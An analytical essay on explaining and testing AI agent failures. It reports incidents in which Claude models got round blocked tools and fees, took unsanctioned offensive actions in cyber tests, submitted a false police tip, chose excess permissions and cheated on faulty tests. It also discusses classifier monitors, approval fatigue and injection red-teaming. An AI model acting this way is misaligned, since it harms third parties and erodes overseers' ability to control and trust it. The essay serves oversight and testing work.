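The evidence was already in Anthropic's own records. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, after the fact. The order of the search probably mattered too. Looking for break-ins first was reasonable, but the tip involved only a public form that anyone may use.

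Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some tests offline, dropped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also said it was changing how it trains models, but acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. Anthropic tried new blocking software on the cases in the report, and the software stopped all of them. This test was necessary but easy, because the company already knew what the software had to catch.

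As Rijo points out, Anthropic doesn't report how many incidents it found, how many records it reviewed or what share of runs went wrong. Its report would also leave out any run in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. These gaps limit any comparison of the three views.

### Reading the cases as missing restrictions

The model could reach public websites and submit forms, and only its instructions limited what it sent. Someone with the software view who had listed those permissions beforehand could have predicted that an unwanted submission like the tip was possible, and that blocking submissions would prevent it. This prediction is useful because it requires no theory of what the model would do.

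It does not show how likely the submission was. A useful comparison is a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It did not do so in the other 34, although they also had internet access, as was standard in the institute's tests. The open connection made the failures possible, but something else determined which runs failed.

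The workarounds are harder to predict on this view. A security tester would expect an attacker to look for gaps in a filter, but would have no particular reason to expect an agent doing a scientific analysis to do the same. Afterwards, the tester can describe each case as a bug: the university's server had a flaw, the state agency's website exposed too much, and the limits on the fetching tool were incomplete. These descriptions are accurate and help whoever has to repair those systems, but Anthropic can't repair every website its models might visit.

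### Reading them as likely continuations

The wording of the tip is the best evidence for the prediction view. A witness who mentions "the description" has normally read one. The model had no description, and wrote a phrase that suits tips in general but not this page. Someone with the prediction view would have expected a model filling in a tip box to write something plausible but untrue. They would have been less sure that it would press "submit", since it could also have written the text as an example and stopped.

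This view is also less helpful for the workarounds. After an error message, another attempt is a likely continuation, but so is an apology with a request for help. Someone who would call either result "the likely text" can explain the workaround only after seeing it.

Knowing what post-training rewarded would make the prediction more precise. Anthropic tested the effect of such rewards by training one of its larger models on 80 sets of tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the retrained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic ran some of the same simulations on the model from before this training, which misbehaved less. So rewarding a model for cheating can make it more likely to do harm to finish a task, including on tasks unlike the ones it trained on.

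Outside developers rarely have this information, and Anthropic itself had trouble keeping track of it. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins it reported in July, but says they weren't the only cause.

### Reading them as goals pursued past obstacles

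People with the agent view would have been best at anticipating the workarounds. They expect a model to look for another way around an obstacle, so they would have worried about a blocked tool or a fee before anything went wrong. Anthropic gave nearly the same warning in August, when it advised outside testers to check that every exercise can be solved. It wrote that agents "will often look for other ways" if they can't complete a task. Anthropic published this before it found the police tip, but it had already begun its review and may have found some of the other cases by then.

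If "persistence" just means working around restrictions, then it is circular to say that a model got round a fee because it is persistent. The word becomes informative when it leads to a further prediction, for example that workarounds will be more common on impossible tasks than on possible ones. A developer could test that by giving an agent the same job twice, once with a working tool and once with a broken one.

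The tip doesn't fit this view well, because no obstacle stood in the model's way and a false lead in a murder case didn't bring it closer to any goal. An investigator who assumed there was a goal might waste time looking for a reason to mislead the police. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". The company adds that further analysis may change this conclusion.

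In its September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic reported that the models kept working on the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to end the task. Their goals were narrow and came from their instructions, so a stronger version of the agent view, in which models have large ambitions of their own, would also have misled people about these incidents.

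In the same assessment, Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later it reported models getting round restrictions during scientific analysis and data collection. The later cases were much milder, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but a reader of the first might not have expected the second. According to a Korean summary by PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer task descriptions could have prevented some of the October failures, but that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

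### How often models cheat

The incidents show what models can do, but not how often they do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, measured how often agents cheat on programming problems when one of the tests that check their code is faulty. Cheating meant writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An agent could instead report the test or submit correct code that failed it. When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

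No one could have worked out that number from any of the three views. A person could know everything a good course teaches about what a language model is and still not know whether a particular model cheats in 7% of runs or 70%.

A developer can use such a rate without deciding whether the model wants anything, because the rate measures only how often an observable event happened across runs. Insurers use accident rates in much the same way, without a theory of each driver's character. If two models are equally good at a job, the one that cheats less in relevant tests is the safer choice, whether the reason is its goals, its habits in continuing text or a bug.

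The developer needs a clear definition of the event and a test that resembles the intended use. How often a model cheats on programming problems doesn't show how often an email assistant would falsely report having sent the invoices. The number of runs also matters. Nine failures in 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for that exercise could easily be anywhere between about 11% and 35%.

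The cheating rate can also change with small details of the set-up. Vaid put other agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file listing each member's submissions. In these teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. The teams' instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so the sentence explained the jump, not the presence of teammates. A developer who measured 7% before adding such a sentence to the prompt would be relying on a figure about six times too low.

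The effect of the sentence fits the agent view, because more agents broke a rule to succeed when they were told what would count as success. The prediction view can also explain the result, since any new sentence in a prompt changes which text is likely to follow, but it would have given less reason to expect cheating to increase rather than decrease.

### Playing a role

Researchers disagree about whether to describe such behaviour in terms of goals at all. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot is best seen as playing a character. More precisely, they argued, it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a human player chooses an object at the start and sticks to it. A model may not have chosen one, so if someone asks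 it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it can name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

On this account, words such as "wants" and "believes" describe the character, so a reader can use them without applying them to the system that plays it. The police tip is an easy case because the model wrote what a witness would say. Anthropic's researchers explore a similar idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, which Anthropic summarises as the view that Claude is "something like a character in an AI-generated story".

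One objection to the role-play account is that a false tip reaches the police whatever character the model was playing. Shanahan and his colleagues had already warned that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do as much harm as a real person under threat. A more serious difficulty is that the account doesn't specify whether a model will play, say, a careful assistant or a determined hacker. Its defenders can reply that the prompt and post-training narrow the choice, so that a hacking exercise, for instance, makes the part of a hacker more likely. This prediction agrees with Anthropic's observation that such exercises are unusually likely to produce this behaviour. The reply works less well for a model that was asked for a statistical analysis.

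### The case for goal language

Dennett argues that people should adopt the intentional stance wherever it predicts well, and this argument applies to the workarounds. The description "It is trying to get the data" covers a flaw in a server, an unpaid fee and an indirect route to a web page, which have almost nothing in common technically. Unlike a list of known bugs, it also covers methods nobody has seen yet.

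Goal language can also suggest experiments. In the break-ins reported in July, Anthropic suspected that the models kept believing they were in a simulation, partly because they had been wrongly told they had no internet access. If that belief was the whole explanation, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. Anthropic edited one record to make this clearer and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from it. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions, so the false belief can't be the full explanation. Anthropic also blames what it calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

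Critics can reply that this success depends on choosing suitable cases. Another paper from Anthropic's researchers, *The Hot Mess of AI*, examines whether AI systems will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. The police tip looks more like the second kind of failure. Someone who explained models only in terms of goals would have had no reason to watch for it.

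### Motives and blame

The other complaint about goal language is that people infer more from it than the evidence supports. Anthropic's researchers describe cases in which a model "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions, and OWASP lists similar behaviour under "rogue agents". A reader could easily infer resentment or a long-term plan, though neither is needed to explain why a model avoided a fee.

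Responsibility may also shift. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, it did for some managers when they thought an "AI employee" had written a document. Similarly, the sentence "Claude decided to send the tip" can draw attention away from the people who gave the model a live internet connection and didn't forbid it to submit forms.

Those who favour goal language can fairly reply that people say a guided missile seeks its target without blaming the missile. The Philadelphia police don't seem to have been confused about blame either. They objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", which describes the tip's effect without assuming a motive, and then directed their demands at technology companies. Avoiding goal language can also mislead. A company that calls a workaround a "glitch" makes it sound like an accident,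 when the company's own training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means.

Investigators can avoid much of the trouble by recording what an agent did before discussing why. Anthropic's researchers recommend looking for concrete acts that developers can measure, such as altering records, mislabelling a transcript and hiding a code change. Investigators can check the first two against a log. The word "hiding" includes a guess about purpose, so it would be better to write that the agent changed the code and left the change out of its report.

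## What each explanation implies for testing and oversight

These courses differ more in how they explain what a language model is than in what they teach people to do with one. The table compares nine courses and two exams. The exams have no exercises, so the third column describes the assumptions in their published objectives instead.

| Course or exam | What the model is said to be | What the exercises assume | Failures covered | Oversight taught |
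|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortSwigger | an algorithm that predicts words | a component that can reach APIs | attacks, including leaks of training data | access checks in the application, user confirmation |
| Microsoft, red teaming | "a supercharged autocomplete" | a text predictor that people can talk round | attacks; invented facts named but not practised | finding and fixing failures before release, spotlighting |
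| SANS SEC411 | a text generator with adjustable randomness | a reader of tokens behind beatable filters | attacks; false claims in one level | filters, monitoring, human approval, pinned tool descriptions |
| SANS SEC545 | no published definition | one part of a larger system | attacks, mostly on the surrounding system | patches, scanning, signing, threat modelling |
| CompTIA SecAI+ | a kind of natural language processing | a system that needs controls | attacks, a list that includes hallucinations | access controls, rate limits, audits, human oversight |
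| ISACA AAISM | no published definition | an asset to manage | risks and incidents in general | human oversight according to risk |
| Feng and Baker-Robinson | probabilistic, with varying output | a tool whose answers students can check | wrong answers and attacks | restricted tools, tasks with known answers |
| Google | an estimator of token probabilities | a counter of word sequences | poor predictions, bias | general advice on bias |
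| Hugging Face | an agent's "Brain" | an agent that completes tasks | unfinished tasks | optional monitoring and evaluation |
| Microsoft, agents for beginners | what lets an agent act through tools | an agent whose actions people can approve and record | attacks | limited access, approval, signed records |
| OpenAI | one part of an agent | an agent that acts for a user | manipulation, confusion between tools | optional guardrails |

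Every security course in the table covers prompt injection, and all but Microsoft's red-teaming series teach at least one limit that software enforces outside the model. The courses disagree most about using prompts as a defence. PortSwigger warns developers not to rely on them, while Microsoft's main defence, spotlighting, works through the prompt.

Some of the courses partly cover failures that happen without an attacker. Feng and Baker-Robinson have students measure wrong answers, and one SANS course has them look for false claims. Another SANS course has a lab called "AI Alignment Issues", in a section about exploiting AI systems. None of the exercises that these courses describe in any detail has students watch an agent look for a way around a blocked tool when nobody is attacking the agent.

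Infosecurity Magazine reports that if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, was among the most common. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be right, and it is a reason to keep teaching injection, but the incident record also gives teachers a reason to cover the failures that people report more often.

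GWU's *Securing AI Systems*, a university training session, has participants classify each failure as a quality issue or a failure of a security boundary. This at least makes them consider that there may be no attacker. But if an assistant misreads a name and emails an invoice to the wrong company, the failure fits both categories. A team that filed it under quality might never check why the assistant was able to email that company.

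### Patching and retesting

A developer with the software view will want to reproduce a failure, fix it and run the same test again. Students in one SEC545 lab do most of this. They demonstrate a flaw that lets an attacker run code through a tool in LangChain, a set of building blocks for language-model applications, and then apply a patch. One passing retest would be good evidence that the patch works, because the patched code will treat the same input the same way each time.

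A single passing test is poor evidence about the model's own behaviour. Suppose an email assistant sends an invoice to the wrong company in 10% of runs, and the developer adds a warning to the system prompt and retests once. Even if the warning does nothing, the retest has a 90% chance of passing. The developer would need 29 passes in a row before the chance of getting that result with a useless warning fell below 5%.

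The developer also has to be testing the same model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) note that one model name can cover several versions, and that providers often mention small updates only in a changelog. In their experiments, a model's resistance to attempts to get around its refusals depended on its version and on quantization, which means storing the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. A failure may therefore disappear because the provider changed something, and another change may bring it back. They recommend recording the exact version or the date of access. All 72 papers on language models and security that they reviewed had at least one of the nine pitfalls they were looking for, so even specialists find these pitfalls hard to avoid.

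Retesting with only the original attack also can't show whthe fix works against other attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a better procedure, used for the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, but withheld a separate set. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on the withheld set. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen. It also missed about 2% of the attacks it used to catch, which a developer who retested only the old failures would not have noticed.

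### How many runs are enough

Under the prediction view, the useful question about a failure is how often it happens. If each run fails with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a failure has a 2% chance of occurring on each run, a developer who runs the test 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 149 runs.

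After a clean test, the developer needs the reverse calculation, which gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no failures in 20 runs, this upper limit is about 14%, and with none in 300 it is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answers and is easy to do mentally.

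With a failure rate of 1%, an assistant that sends 1,000 emails a day would send about ten of them wrongly. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down from 1% to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 test runs without a failure, and would have to repeat them whenever the model or the prompt changed. For a failure that is rare but very harmful, it is usually much easier to remove the permission that makes it possible.

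*LLM Security* (2026), part of a course for developers, says that "ad-hoc poking finds the easy bugs" and recommends a test harness for the rest, which is a program that sends an application a library of test cases and reports what got through. The course uses the harness for attacks, but a developer could also use it to test ordinary requests, such as asking the assistant to deal with the overdue accounts. The harness should check the outbox as well as the assistant's report.

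### When the arithmetic fails

These formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, but real tests often violate both assumptions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 72 scenarios in which outside text contained a planted instruction. The testers ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. About 42 of the 720 worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer, so at least some of the attacks were capable of succeeding. If we treat the 720 attempts as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, so they may not be independent. If each scenario either always works or never does, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the limit is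 about 4%. The appropriate limit is probably between the two.

Neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts. The attacks were tuned against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not retuned for the models tested. An input that makes the assistant fail may turn up in only one in a million ordinary emails, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time.

A mismatch between test and deployment can be just as misleading without an attacker. Suppose 4% of a company's emails concern two customers with similar names, and the assistant mixes them up half the time, for a failure rate of 2%. A random sample of 300 real emails would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if the developer writes 300 test emails without thinking of similar names, the assistant may pass them all, and the formula will then give a limit of 1%, half the true rate. That limit is valid only for emails like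 the ones the developer wrote. A change to the prompt can also make test results misleading, as with the single sentence that raised cheating by coding agents from 7% to 44%.

### Looking for other routes

Someone with the agent view would also worry that a model may act differently when its input suggests a test. A developer could check by writing two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test Company Ltd, and one with realistic details. The developer would run both in an isolated copy of the system with the same tool blocked. Small differences take many runs to detect. If the model worked around the block in 2% of runs of one version and 4% of the other, the developer would need about 1,140 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

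A difference between the versions wouldn't prove that the model was hiding anything. On the prediction view, different text makes different continuations likely, so some change is unsurprising. Under either explanation, the developer shouldn't trust the rate from the artificial version if the two differ. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the model might still respond to the realistic version as it would to a test.

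The agent view also affects where a developer puts limits. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A rule about the internal drive would not have helped, because the risk came from the public site. For the email assistant, a rule about customer data leaving the company should therefore cover calendar invitations and shared files as well as mail.

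Monitoring needs to cover sequences of actions too. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule applies the agent view sensibly, since an agent that keeps getting blocked may be looking for a gap, and it works equally well if the agent is only repeating a mistake. But counting blocks does not detect an agent that finds an unguarded route on its second try. To detect that, somebody has to compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Claude had not run into any obstacle, and the mismatch with the request was the only sign of trouble.

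### What human approvers catch

Several of the courses recommend asking a person before the agent acts. Measurements from 2026 suggest that this often works badly.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read some things closely, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

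A controlled experiment gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

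Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would have helped very little. The reviewers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the reviewers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A security team that multiplies the miss rates of two layers, as if they were independent, will therefore overestimate the protection from using both.

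The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they care about. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. A coding session with dozens of requests is a hard case, and someone who approves three payments a week may do much better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, which makes this comparison weaker than the experiment.

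People also switch approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue and describes a sandbox as one alternative. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage from a bad command, but someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

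### What an approver needs to see

The decline over a session suggests requiring approval only for a few important actions. Even then, a person can't judge an action without knowing its effects. Anthropic improved its classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The same command to send code to a repository can be routine or cause a serious leak, depending on who can read the repository. The experiment with Apollo tested a classifier, not people, but a human reviewer without those facts would have to guess.

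The approval screen for the invoices should show the recipient's full address, whether the company has written to it before, the attachments, and the message that led to the request. If the screen shows only "Send ten invoices?", even a careful reviewer couldn't tell that the recipient is a stranger.

Ordinary software should fill in the approval screen from the action the agent is about to take. If the model writes the description, the same mistake can appear in both the action and the description. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list this among OWASP's risks for agents, noting that "confident, polished explanations" have led people to approve harmful actions. OWASP says developers can build the approval step into the tool that acts or into the system behind it. Either is much safer than telling the assistant in the prompt to ask first.

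### Matching controls to views

The limits on tools and permissions that PortSwigger and OWASP recommend are sound under all three explanations, because they work the same way whatever led the model to act. Rate limits and logs are also useful under any of the explanations, though they only reduce the damage. In September 2026 OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a set of guidance on enforcing such limits while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said security should assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", which covers incidents with and without an attacker.

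Other controls work only if a particular explanation of the failure is correct. TCM Security's *Securing AI Applications* lists temperature among its settings for secure configuration, but lowering it helps only if the harmful output is an unlikely one that the model picked by chance. Filters for suspicious input help only if somebody wrote something suspicious, so they will pass an innocent request that the assistant then misunderstands. Spotlighting can't help when the model misreads the user's own words.

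Repeated testing comes from the prediction view, and comparing realistic tasks with artificial ones comes from the agent view, but both give useful results whichever view a developer holds.

Course notes from the university LMU tell students that they can't use the traditional defences from web security against prompt injection. That is true of checking input for forbidden patterns, but some other web defences still help. *LLM Security* describes an attack in which a model's answer contains a link that the user's browser loads automatically, sending private text to the attacker. Restricting which outside sites the page can contact is an old web defence, and it limits this leak whatever caused the model to write the link.

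Permissions don't stop an assistant from falsely reporting that it has sent every invoice. A short, ordinary program can catch the false report by comparing the invoices due with the mail server's record of sent mail, but a developer will write one only after considering that the assistant's report might be wrong.
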